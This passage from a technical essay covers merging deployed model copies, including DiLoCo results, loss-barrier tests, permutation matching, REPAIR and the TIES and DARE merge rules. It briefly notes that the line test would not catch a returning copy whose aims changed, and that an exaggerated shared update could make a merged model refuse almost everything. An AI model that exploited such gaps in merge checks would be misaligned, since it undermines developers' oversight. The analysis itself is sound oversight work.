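Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) adapted federated averaging to train language models across several data centres with slow connections between them. Their method, *DiLoCo* (Distributed Low-Communication), gives each data centre a worker with its own copy of the model and its own share of the text. Each worker takes *H* "inner" training steps with AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, which adjusts the step size for each weight according to that weight's recent gradients. The workers then send back their updates, and an "outer" optimiser applies the average to the shared model.

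Plain federated averaging would simply add the average update, *d*. Douillard and colleagues found that this performed poorly, so DiLoCo adds momentum, a running total *v* of past updates:

*v* ← 0.9*v* + *d*
shared weights ← shared weights + 0.7(*d* + 0.9*v*).

The other methods are special cases of this procedure. With one inner step and plain gradient descent at both levels, it is ordinary training on many machines. With plain outer averaging, it is federated averaging. If it merges only once, at the end, it is the simplest form of model merging.

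Momentum would make it harder to trace changes in the shared model to the deployed copies that contributed them. If the average update raises one weight by 1, the formula raises that weight by 1.33 at that merge. If later updates never touch the weight, the running total will raise it by another 5.67 over the following merges, for a total of 7. When a model is learning language from scratch, successive updates keep correcting this, and a direction that persists is usually a good one. With deployed copies, a change that one copy contributed in March would still be moving the shared model in April, and a log that listed only April's updates would attribute it to the wrong copies.

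In the main DiLoCo experiment, eight workers continued training a model of 150 million weights, merging every 500 steps for 128 rounds. Douillard and colleagues sorted the text into clusters of similar documents and gave each worker a different kind. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Ordinary training with the same computation and number of steps reached 15.30, although it communicated 500 times as often. A single machine that took eight times as many steps did better than both, at 14.72, so splitting the work still wasted some of the data.

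The interval between merges mattered less than the federated results suggest. Merging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. How the text was divided among workers also made little difference. Eight workers finished at a perplexity of 15.02 on clustered text and 15.08 on randomly divided text. The workers' updates were less similar in direction when their text differed, especially with more clusters, but averaging them did no visible harm. When half of all reports failed to arrive and the affected workers continued from their own weights, perplexity rose by only 2.1%.

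### Larger models, more copies and longer intervals

Three later projects tested how far this robustness extends. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 35 million to 10 billion weights. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (April 2026), by a Google team led by Douillard, Rush, Donchev and Charles, introduced a method that lets workers merge without waiting for one another. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, July 2026) tried replacing DiLoCo's plain average with existing methods for merging specialist models, and its best variant is IsoLoCo.

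| Experiment | Model size (weights) | Workers | Steps between merges | With merging | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 35 million | 8 | 30 | loss 3.621 | loss 3.485 |
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion | 8 | 30 | loss 2.351 | loss 2.326 |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 2 | 30 | loss 2.086 | loss 2.090 |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 4 | 30 | loss 2.096 | loss 2.090 |
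| Decoupled DiLoCo | 5 billion | 8 | 24 | text score 69.8 | text score 70.1 |
| Horoi and colleagues, DiLoCo | 178 million | 8 | 240 | loss 3.008 | loss 2.881 |
| Horoi and colleagues, IsoLoCo | 178 million | 8 | 240 | loss 2.991 | loss 2.881 |
| Horoi and colleagues, DiLoCo | 178 million | 128 | 30 | loss 3.355 | loss 2.881 |
| Horoi and colleagues, IsoLoCo | 178 million | 128 | 30 | loss 3.160 | loss 2.881 |

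Merging raises the loss less in larger models. With eight workers, Charles and colleagues found that the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training at 35 million weights but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With four workers, the gap grew from 0.18% at 4 billion weights to 0.29% at 10 billion, but at those sizes the researchers predicted the training settings from smaller models instead of searching for the best ones.

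Part of DiLoCo's success does not depend on merging. Charles and colleagues also ran it with a single worker, which leaves nothing to average and keeps only the occasional momentum step. This version beat ordinary training at every model size, so it is the fairer baseline for measuring how much averaging several copies raises the loss. Eight workers had a loss 4.0% higher than this baseline at 35 million weights and 1.5% higher at 2.4 billion.

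More workers make the result worse when the total amount of text stays fixed. In experiments by Horoi and colleagues, DiLoCo's loss was 2.4% higher than ordinary training's with eight workers and 16.5% higher with 128, the largest number they tried. A company with a thousand deployed copies would be far outside that range. But its copies would bring in new experience, whereas adding workers in these tests divided the same text into smaller shares.

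Longer intervals can also raise the model's loss. When Horoi and colleagues lengthened the interval from 30 steps to 240, DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.950 to 3.008. Charles and colleagues found the same pattern with intervals of up to 300 steps, although the rise was smaller in larger models. Their worst results, however, came from merging after every step. An earlier finding by Douillard and colleagues may help explain this. Workers' updates agreed more when the interval was longer, probably because averaging over many steps cancels some of the random noise in each one. Copies that merge too often may therefore send back mostly noise.

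The merge method mattered less than the number of workers. With eight workers and 30 steps, plain averaging without momentum gave a loss of 2.990. TIES and DARE, which discard some of each update before combining them, gave 2.997 and 2.993. The method behind IsoLoCo, which breaks the averaged update for each weight matrix into independent directions and sets all their strengths to the mean, gave 2.929. Adding momentum brought the loss down to 2.889. Most of the benefit came from weakening a few very strong directions rather than strengthening the weak ones.

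IsoLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo shrank as the interval between merges grew, from 0.061 at 30 steps to 0.050 at 60, 0.032 at 120 and 0.017 at 240. Horoi and colleagues emphasise that IsoLoCo did better at every interval, but the trend is discouraging for copies that learn apart for much longer. One of the methods they rejected keeps extra information specific to each model. They think that information is unnecessary when workers train briefly on the same task, so their ranking of the methods might change for copies with different jobs.

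Deployed copies won't all be ready to merge at the same moment, and Decoupled DiLoCo addresses the same problem among training workers. It splits the model into 24 pieces and merges one piece at each step, using whichever workers have reported while the others keep training. Workers that have processed more text get more weight. On a model of 5 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens, it averaged 69.8 on seven language benchmarks, against 70.1 for ordinary training, and 58.8 on seven image benchmarks, against 58.7. With simulated hardware failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, the language average was still 69.8, and the system used 88% of its computing time productively, compared with 58% for ordinary training.

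The most useful test for deployed agents was a separate one with machines of different speeds. When the server waited for all eight workers before merging, the language score was 54.4 and the image score was 37.6. When it merged as soon as any one worker reported, the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. Waiting briefly so that several workers could join each merge brought them to 55.3 and 37.0. A developer who merged copies one at a time, as each finished a project, might lose quality in the same way and would do better to collect several first.

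### From data centres to different jobs

A DiLoCo worker with many chips can complete the hundreds of steps between merges in minutes, but it reads a lot of text in that time. Each worker in the 2023 experiment processed 512 passages of 1,024 tokens per step, or about 262 million tokens in 500 steps. The deployed copy in the earlier bandwidth example handles 100 million tokens in a month. If it adjusted its weights once an hour, it would take about 720 steps a month, which is within the range of intervals that Douillard and colleagues tested. Merging once a month would therefore not be extreme in either tokens or steps.

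The two-copy example shows, however, that drift depends on how close each copy gets to the optimum for its own data, not only on time or the number of steps. A worker training on a varied cluster of web text comes nowhere near that optimum in 500 steps. An agent that processes similar insurance claims all month may get much closer, especially if it practises each kind of task many times. The same number of steps could therefore take the agent much further from the other copies.

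Conflict between the copies' jobs matters even more. DiLoCo's workers all learn to predict the next token and differ only in which text they see. A large network can respond one way to a legal contract and another way to a computer program, so what one worker learns need not contradict what another learns. The devices in the 2018 experiments were learning different answers to the same question, and their merges were far worse. Deployed copies would probably fall between these cases. An agent at a law firm and one at a games studio would mostly meet different inputs, and what they learn from those inputs may merge about as well as what DiLoCo's workers learn.

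Some of what they learned would conflict, though. One client might reward its agent for asking permission before every change, while another penalises its agent for interrupting. Both agents face the same choice in similar situations, so their jobs push the shared model in opposite directions, as A's and B's did. Habits of asking, refusing and obeying apply to nearly all jobs, so they are probably more prone to this kind of conflict than specialised knowledge. These habits would also have to stay the same for the copies to remain one mind.

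These experiments could miss the loss of one worker's learning, because Charles et al. and Horoi et al. report how well the merged model predicts a general sample of text on average. Douillard et al. divided text into clusters of unequal size and found that giving larger clusters more weight improved the overall score. With deployed copies, the same weighting would reduce the influence of the rarest job.

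Longer intervals between merges make oversight easier. The model in the 2023 experiment was not yet serving anyone, so nobody needed to check it after each of its 128 merges. Hourly merging would produce 720 new models a month, each needing tests before release, compared with one for monthly merging. Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves time for automatic tests but not for much human judgement. A developer could still let copies merge often on a private branch and release the result only after slower checks.

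A developer could find the right interval by merging copies after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps and repeating the comparison with pooled retraining each time. The copies would have jobs that reward different behaviour on some of the same inputs. None of the DiLoCo experiments did this, because all their workers had the same objective.

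## Checking whether two copies can be averaged at all

Before merging two copies, a developer can test whether their average will work as a model. The plain average is the midpoint of the straight line between the two copies' weights, and the other points between them are models that mix the copies in unequal shares. The developer runs several models along this line on the same test examples. If the error stays about as low as the copies' own, the average will at least function. If the error rises between the copies, the average may be useless even if both copies are excellent.

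### The loss barrier

Let *A* and *B* be the two copies' weights and *L* the loss. The model a fraction λ of the way from *A* to *B* has the weights (1 − λ)*A* + λ*B*. The loss barrier is the highest loss anywhere on the line, minus the average loss of the two ends:

barrier = max *L*((1 − λ)*A* + λ*B*) − ½[*L*(*A*) + *L*(*B*)], for λ from 0 to 1.

*BUMP* (2026) defines a version of the barrier for accuracy, which compares the lowest accuracy on the line with the average at the ends. When the barrier is close to zero, researchers call the two models linearly mode connected. A "mode" is one of the many low-loss solutions that training can reach.

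Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) set a practical standard for the test in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the two copies and counted it as flat if it rose by less than 2 percentage points, to allow for noise. A developer needs to check more than the midpoint because a merge that weights one copy more heavily lands elsewhere on the line.

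The formula assumes that the two ends have similar losses, but specialised copies often don't. In the earlier example of two copies that share a single weight, complete local training takes copy A to *w* = 0 and copy B to *w* = 10, where their total losses across both jobs are 450 and 50 respectively. The loss falls smoothly almost all the way from A to B, yet the formula gives a barrier of 200. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by comparing the loss at each point with the same mix of the two end losses, so a model a quarter of the way from A to B is compared with three-quarters of A's loss plus a quarter of B's. This gives a barrier of 0.

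The merge in that example is still poor, because the midpoint's total loss is 125, while copy B alone has 50 and the best shared weight has 45. A high barrier rules out plain averaging, but a low barrier doesn't show that the average kept what the copies learned. The developer still needs to compare the average with pooled retraining to check that.

### Splitting one training run in two

Frankle and colleagues used the test to find out when training commits a network to one solution. They trained an image classifier for a certain number of steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end on the same images, but in different random orders and with different random alterations. They then measured the barrier between the finished copies and repeated the experiment, splitting at other points in training.

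| Network | Images | Earliest split that left the copies connected |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | Start of training |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.5% of the way through |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | Large photographs (ImageNet) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | Large photographs (ImageNet) | 20% |

When Frankle and colleagues split any network but the smallest at the start of training, the error along the path between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. Later splits lowered this barrier, but they also left the copies less time to grow apart, which could have explained the pattern by itself. The team therefore gave two of the networks a full-length training run after every split, and the barriers hardly changed. Once the network had reached a certain state, further training on the same data did not separate its copies.

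This is encouraging for deployed copies, which separate only after the shared model has finished pretraining. *Model Merging*, a tutorial by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, collects supporting evidence. Pretraining on ImageNet consistently removed the barrier between networks that later trained on clip art or quick drawings. Language models fine-tuned on different datasets for the same task also end up close together in weight space.

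Frankle's copies, however, learned from the same images, while deployed copies would have different experiences. The tutorial also reports that the more tasks there are, the further averaged models fall behind a single model trained on all of them.

### Identical networks whose average does nothing

Networks that start from different random weights fail the test partly because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Two networks with two hidden units each are enough to show this. Each unit multiplies the input by its input weight, sets the result to zero if it is negative, and then multiplies it by its output weight. The network's output is the sum of its units' outputs.

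| Network | First unit (input, output) | Second unit (input, output) | What it computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | *y* = *x* |
| B | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | *y* = *x* |
| Average | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | *y* = 0 |

For *x* = 3, A's first unit contributes 3 and its second contributes nothing. For *x* = −3, the first contributes nothing, while the second turns −3 into 3 and then back into −3. Network B has the same units in the opposite order, so it gives the same answers. Averaging the two combines each unit with the wrong partner, and every weight cancels. The model a fraction λ along the line computes

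*y* = (1 − 2λ)²*x*.

A quarter of the way from A to B, the interpolated network returns only a quarter of the right answer. For an example where *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, the squared error rises from 0 at A to 0.56 at that point and 1 at the midpoint, then falls back to 0 at B. The barrier of 1 equals the loss of a network that always answers zero.

Mathematicians call this freedom to reorder units permutation symmetry. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculated that a three-layer network with 512 units per layer has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings. The random starting weights and the random order of the data determine which ordering a training run ends up with, so two separate runs have practically no chance of ending up with the same one. Copies of one shared model begin with their units in the same order, so averaging them combines each unit with its counterpart.

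### Matching the units before averaging

Ainsworth and colleagues reorder one network's units to match the other's and then average. Reordering leaves the network's answers unchanged as long as the next layer's weights move with the units. They tried three ways of finding the right order:

- Activation matching runs both networks on the same examples and pairs units that respond alike.
- Weight matching pairs units whose weights are similar and needs no data.
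- Learned matching starts from a weight match and adjusts the order by training, so as to lower the loss at the midpoint.

In the tiny networks, weight matching scores a pair of units by multiplying their corresponding weights and adding the results. A's first unit scores (1 × −1) + (1 × −1) = −2 with B's first unit and +2 with B's second. The total score is −4 with B as it is and +4 with its units swapped. After the swap, B is identical to A and their average computes *y* = *x*.

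Deep networks are harder to match because the best order for the units in one layer depends on the order in the neighbouring layers. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best match for all layers at once is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. They instead match one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeat until nothing improves. This usually takes seconds to a few minutes. Learned matching gave slightly lower barriers but took far more computation.

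Matching removed the barrier between networks that read handwritten digits. For ResNets trained on small photographs, the barrier shrank as the networks became wider and reached zero for the widest. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by only 67%. Barriers also remained between narrow networks and between networks early in training. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed weights by hand for which no reordering works, so whether matching succeeds depends on which solutions ordinary training finds.

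One experiment resembles merging copies that have different jobs. Two networks learned to recognise the same 100 kinds of object, but each saw 80% of the images for half of the kinds and only 20% for the rest. The matched average of the two had a lower loss on the full test set than either network, but was no more accurate. A network trained on all the images did better still.

### Restoring the signals that averaging weakens

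Matching alone still left many deep networks with high barriers, and Jordan and colleagues traced this to what they call variance collapse. A unit's signal changes from one input to the next, and later layers use these changes to tell inputs apart. Averaging two units that only partly agree cancels some of the variation. If both signals vary by the same amount and have a correlation *r*, then

variance after averaging = (0.5 + 0.5*r*) × variance before.

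In the tiny networks, the first units receive the signals *x* and −*x*, so *r* is −1 and averaging removes all the variance, whereas matching the units first raises *r* to 1 and preserves it. Matched units in real networks typically have an *r* of about 0.4, so averaging them loses about 30% of the variance. The formula is exact only for the first layer, but the losses should compound. If every layer kept 70% of the variance it received, only 2.8% would remain after ten layers. Jordan and colleagues found that variance fell more than tenfold by the last layers of two standard image networks.

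The REPAIR correction rescales and shifts each unit's signal in the averaged network so that its mean and spread match the average of the two original networks' values. It needs about 5,000 training examples to measure the signals, but no further training.

| Network | Test | Original networks | Matched and averaged | After REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 66.0% | 94.1% |
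| ResNet50 | ImageNet | about 77% | under 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet50, double width | ImageNet | about 77% | under 1% | 64.2% |

A merge that lowers accuracy from 77% to 56.5% is a bad one, even though the merged model still works. The correction helped more in the split-data experiment, where the best mixture of the two networks had a loss of 1.30, compared with 1.73 for Ainsworth and colleagues.

Jordan and colleagues also explained why matching alone had seemed to work so well in *Git Re-Basin*. Ainsworth's team had replaced the usual batch normalisation in their ResNets with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals separately for each input. In one comparison, the average of the matched copies reached 90.3% accuracy with layer normalisation and 32.3% with batch normalisation, and REPAIR brought both above 93%. Language models normally use layer normalisation or a close variant, so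 variance collapse is probably less of a problem for them.

To merge more than two unrelated networks, Git Re-Basin matches each one to the average of all the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this average may be useless, as it was for the tiny networks. It proposes merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 networks would take ten rounds.

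Copies with a common ancestor should not need this, but testing them in pairs raises a similar problem. A thousand copies form 499,500 pairs, and even if every pair passed, the average of all thousand would not lie on any of the lines tested between pairs, so the developer has to test that average directly.

### Robots that learned apart

In *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2024), Wang, Zhang and colleagues used matching to combine what separate robots had learned. Each robot trains its own policy, the network that turns sensor readings into movements, and sends back only the weights. This takes megabytes a day, compared with terabytes for pooled recordings. The policies are recurrent, meaning they carry an internal state from one moment to the next, so reordering a layer's units also requires reordering the weights that connect the layer to its own previous state.

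Their method, FLEET-MERGE, repeats these steps:

1. The server averages all the policies to get a reference policy.
2. A sample of the policies then adjust the order of their units by gradient steps, each on its own robot's data, to lower the loss at random points between that policy and the reference. At this stage a unit can be partly paired with several others.
3. The method rounds these partial pairings to a strict one-to-one order, and the server averages again.

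Wang and colleagues tested it on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated manipulation tasks, and on Fleet-Tools, their own simulated benchmark in which a robot arm turns nuts with a wrench, hits with a hammer, scoops with a spatula and splits with a knife. The policies learned by imitating demonstrations. Most experiments used five datasets, and the researchers varied how different their mixtures of tasks were.

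FLEET-MERGE reportedly beat the baselines, which included plain averaging and Git Re-Basin, by over 50%. The merged policy performed well on nearly all the Meta-World tasks, and for some tasks there was almost no barrier between the original policies. A merged policy also controlled a real robot arm in a hammering task. Because the baselines do badly on separately trained policies, the 50% gain is good evidence that matching matters but little evidence of how competent the merged robots were. Training one policy on the pooled data remained the upper limit.

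Wang and colleagues also merged policies repeatedly during training, as federated averaging does, so all the robots' policies had a common ancestor after the first merge. Performance fell only gradually as the robots trained longer between merges. Matching still helped in this setup, which is the closest to a fleet of deployed copies. Federated averaging did better on both benchmarks when it used FLEET-MERGE to combine the policies.

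### Language models that trained separately

Reordering units is only one way to change a language model's weights without changing its answers. Language models use a design called the transformer, in which layers pass information along as a list of numbers for each token. Rotating that list leaves the output unchanged if every layer reads and writes in the rotated coordinates. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extended matching to changes of this kind.

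Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied the approach to models with about 7 billion weights. They transformed both models at once and trained the transformations to lower the loss at random points on the line between the two models. For the largest models, this took about a day on four graphics processors. In the table, lower perplexity means better prediction of Wikipedia text, and the barrier is measured in the logarithm of perplexity.

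| Pair of models | Perplexity of the originals | Midpoint before alignment | Midpoint after alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 17.7 and 17.6 | 1,760 | 22.3 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 13.2 and 13.0 | 558 | 15.7 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face, 1.8 billion | 15.7 and 15.0 | 27,900 | 26.7 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 10.8 and 11.6 | 30,600 | 51.8 | 1.53 |

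Plain weight matching did not help at this scale. The barrier between the billion-weight Pythia models was 4.75 with matching and 4.60 without it. The two models in each Pythia pair were trained on nearly the same text, with duplicates removed for one of them, while the Hugging Face models were trained on different collections. Li and Shen could not explain why OLMo was so much harder, but suggest that training data, starting weights and the course of training all play a part.

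The low barriers also overstate how well these merges worked. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original billion-weight Pythia answered 83.9% correctly, while the midpoint answered 64.4% correctly with alignment and 35.5% without it. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy fell from 71.0% for the original to 56.4% for the aligned midpoint, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Li and Shen had trained the alignment on Wikipedia text too, and some points near the ends of the line predicted that text better than either original model, so the alignment had probably adapted the mixtures to Wikipedia as well as lining up the weights. A developer who used general text to measure the barrier between an accounting copy and a legal copy could likewise overestimate how well they would merge.

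Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of many smaller networks. These experts can also come in any order. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports linear connectivity across several such designs once the experts and their units are in matching order.

### How much a copy can change and still come back

Sutton asked whether a copy could change too much to rejoin the original. For weights, the answer depends most on whether the copies share a starting point. Copies trained briefly from one pretrained model usually have little or no loss barrier between them, though some merges of such copies collapse anyway. Models with separate random starts usually have a high barrier, and for large ones even elaborate matching recovers only part of their ability. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*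 (2026) connects this to the distance between the weights. The closer two sets of weights are, the tighter the theoretical limit on how badly their merge can perform, and models fine-tuned from one checkpoint stay closer together.

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler of Amazon tested how the length of separate training affects this in *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026). They fine-tuned copies of the 0.8, 2 and 4 billion-weight versions of Qwen 3.5 for mathematics, programming, following instructions, multilingual work and safety. Each copy trained a rank-16 adapter, which the researchers saved at eight points, from a quarter to five times the amount of training that suited it best. The barrier between copies rose steadily as training went on but stayed below 0.35.

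The plain average was already losing accuracy by then. It did best when the copies had trained for a quarter to three-quarters of their ideal time. At five times the ideal, its accuracy over four of the domains had fallen by 14 to 23 percentage points, and in mathematics by as much as 45. The copies could still be averaged, but plain averaging was losing what they had learned. Methods that discard part of each update before combining them worked much better after long training.

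Kozodoi and colleagues think the adapters kept the barrier low because a rank-16 change can't take a copy far from the shared model. A copy that updates all its weights for months has no such limit. The copies in their study also learned from only 10,000 examples each, and all belonged to one family of models. Ainsworth and colleagues cite earlier work that found barriers even between fine-tuned models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* adds that success also depends on whether two models solve a task in similar ways internally, which the height of the barrier doesn't show.

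The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) shows that different optimisers can lead networks to solutions with a barrier between them. Switching only some copies to a new optimiser halfway through a merge interval would therefore be an avoidable risk.

A change of architecture is harder to undo. If a laboratory adds layers to one copy or widens its existing ones, some of its weights have no counterpart in the other copies, so they can't be averaged directly. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* suggests that alignment can extend to models of different widths, but Li and Shen's method needs models with the same design, dimensions and vocabulary. The developer could still use distillation to transfer what such a copy had learned to the shared model, or retrain the shared model on the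 copy's logs.

A developer could run the line test on each copy and the shared model between merges, and merge a copy early if its barrier began to rise. Sutton also feared that a returning copy might corrupt the original, and the test doesn't protect against that. It measures only the error on examples the developer chose, so a copy whose aims had changed could pass if it still did its job well and the error stayed low along the line to the shared model.

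## Combining copies that learned different jobs

Even if the line test finds no barrier, the developer has to choose a rule for combining copies that learned different jobs. Averaging is the simplest rule, but it dilutes what only one copy learned. Adding the updates keeps each one whole, but it moves the shared model much further from its starting weights than any single copy moved. Most rules that researchers proposed between 2022 and 2024 are designed to keep more of each update than averaging does while avoiding the damage adding can cause.

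### Averaging copies that learned the same job

Plain averaging gives each of the *k* copies an equal share:

merged weights = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ) / *k*.

In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged 72 versions of CLIP, a model that links images with text. Every version had learned to classify the same ImageNet photographs, but with different training settings. The average got 80.0% of the standard test images right, slightly below the best single version at 80.4%. On five other test sets, including one of sketches, the average scored 51.5% and the best single version scored 47.8%.

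The researchers then ranked the versions by their accuracy on held-out images and added them to the average one at a time, keeping a version only if the average did not get worse. This "greedy soup" reached 81.0% on the standard test and 50.8% on the others.

In experiments that averaged pairs of versions trained on the same job, the gain tended to be larger when the two updates were closer to right angles. The shared part of the updates was probably the useful learning, and much of the rest was random variation from training that averaging cancelled out. When copies learn different jobs, the differences between their updates also include what each job taught.

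### Averaging or adding

Adding starts from the updates instead of the full weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call each update a task vector and combine them as

merged weights = starting weights + λ(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₖ).

The developer chooses a single number for the scale λ. Setting it to 1/*k* gives the plain average, and setting it to 1 adds every update in full.

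Suppose 100 copies have learned unrelated things, and their updates are perpendicular to one another and each have length 1. Averaging the updates keeps only 1% of each and moves the model just 0.1 from its starting weights. Adding them keeps every update in full but moves the model √100 = 10 from the start. No copy moved more than 1, so the copies' own test results give little evidence about how the summed model will behave.

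Whether the distance does harm depends on how each job responds to the other copies' changes. Suppose a copy's own update removes all the error on its job, and the job's loss is bowl-shaped. Let *s* be how steeply that loss rises along another copy's update, compared with along its own. After the merge, the share of the original error that remains is

(1 − λ)² + (*k* − 1)*s*λ².

The first term is the part of the copy's own update that the merge left out, and the second is the harm from everyone else's. The best scale is

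λ = 1 / (1 + (*k* − 1)*s*),

and the share of the copy's gain that survives at that scale is the same number. If jobs ignored one another's changes (*s* = 0), adding would keep everything. If each job were as sensitive to the others' changes as to its own (*s* = 1), the plain average would be the best choice, and with 100 copies it would still keep only 1% of the gain.

| Copies merged | Share of each update in the average | Distance of the average from the start | Distance of the sum from the start | Gain kept at the best scale if *s* = 0.01 |
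|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.71 | 1.4 | 99% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.35 | 2.8 | 93% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.03 | 32 | 9% |

A sensitivity of 1% hardly matters when two copies merge, but it removes half the gain when a hundred merge and nearly all of it when a thousand do.

Real copies would also learn some things in common. If every update contained the same shared part, of length 0.3, averaging the updates would preserve it, but summing them would give it a length of 30, a hundred times too strong. A change that made every copy slightly more cautious could leave the summed model refusing almost everything. The developer can't solve this by subtracting the average from each update and adding up the remainders, because the remainders always sum to zero. To preserve what each copy learned separately without exaggerating what they all learned, the developer needs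 a rule that treats different weights differently.

Adding updates works well for a few tasks. Ilharco and colleagues trained CLIP separately on eight image tasks, including recognising car models, traffic signs and satellite pictures, and used held-out examples to choose how much to scale the updates. Sums of two updates kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best sum of all eight kept 91.2%. Most updates were nearly perpendicular to each other, except those for related tasks such as reading digits. This is weak evidence that the jobs don't interfere, because two random directions in a space of millions of weights are almost always nearly perpendicular.

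Two of their other findings are relevant to how copies should train between merges. Raising the learning rate hurt the merged model more than it hurt the specialists. When they added together updates from partway through training on two tasks, the merged model's accuracy levelled off after a few hundred training steps, so longer training added little.

Adding also makes oversight easier, because a developer who has stored each copy's update can subtract one from the sum and remove exactly the weight changes it contributed. Ilharco and colleagues also used subtraction to reduce an unwanted behaviour. They trained GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting update from the original model. The share of its output that a classifier rated toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and its prediction of ordinary text barely changed.

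### Settling conflicts weight by weight

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed a rule that averages some changes and keeps others whole. They had found that the largest 20% of the entries in an update gave about the same performance as the whole update. They also found that even two models often push the same weight in opposite directions, and that such conflicts become more common as more models join. TIES has three steps:

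1. In each update, keep the largest changes, usually the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the changes that remain. The sign of the total decides which way the weight will move.
3. Average only the changes with that sign, ignoring zeros, then multiply by a scale and add the result to the starting weight.

In the example below, three copies have each changed four weights, and the rule keeps the two largest changes in each copy.

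| Weight | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C | Average | Sum | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only copy A made a large change to weight 1, and TIES keeps that change in full, as the sum does. Copies B and C both raised weight 2, and TIES averages their changes, whereas the sum overshoots. TIES would also preserve the client's filing rules from the earlier example if the change that encodes them were among that copy's largest.

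For weight 3, the merge keeps copy A's change and discards copy B's. Copy B's job needed a lower weight but gets a higher one, so on this weight the merged model suits that job less well than the old shared model did. The rule assumes that the largest changes matter most and that different jobs mostly change different weights.

Much of the remaining gap between merging and joint training comes from choosing the wrong signs. On eleven language tasks, TIES scored 66.4, compared with 58.0 for averaging and 73.1 for one model trained on all the tasks. When Yadav and colleagues took the signs from the jointly trained model instead of electing them, the merged model scored 72.0. But getting those signs required the joint training that merging is meant to replace.

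TIES may not help when the copies do similar work. In Horoi and colleagues' DiLoCo experiments, where all the workers were learning to predict text, it did slightly worse than a plain average.

### Dropping most of each update at random

DARE thins out each update before the merge. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set a random fraction *p* of an update's entries to zero and enlarge the others to make up for the loss:

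new entry = 0 with probability *p*, otherwise old entry / (1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.9, DARE keeps a tenth of the entries and multiplies them by ten. Suppose a unit receives small changes through 1,000 weights, each adding 0.001 to its signal, for a total of 1. After DARE, about 100 changes remain, each adding 0.01, so the total is still about 1. The error is typically around 9%, or 30% if the unit has only 100 weights. This may be why larger models tolerated more dropping. A mathematics model with 70 billion weights still worked well with 99% of its update dropped, while versions with 7 and 13 billion did not.

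The thinned updates of two copies rarely overlap. With *p* at 0.9, both would keep a change to the same weight only 1% of the time. But enlarging the surviving entries makes each update about 3.2 times as long, so the sum of 100 perpendicular updates, each originally of length 1, would be 32 from the starting weights instead of 10. A skill that depends on a change to a single weight would be lost nine times in ten, and the rest of the time that change would be ten times too large.

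Yu and colleagues combined three models with 13 billion weights each, one specialised in following instructions, one in mathematics and one in programming. They used DARE to remove part of each model's update, then added the updates together using a tuned scaling factor.

| Test | Best of the three models | All three merged |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 67.2 | 69.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 64.2 | 56.5 |
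| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 36.6 | 23.2 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 34.0 | 31.6 |

The merged model improved at following instructions and got worse at everything else. Merging only two models could work better. For example, merging the instruction and mathematics models produced a model that solved 66.3% of the school problems, more than the mathematics model alone. Yu and colleagues attributed part of the decline in programming to the programming specialist, which was worse at programming than the instruction model.

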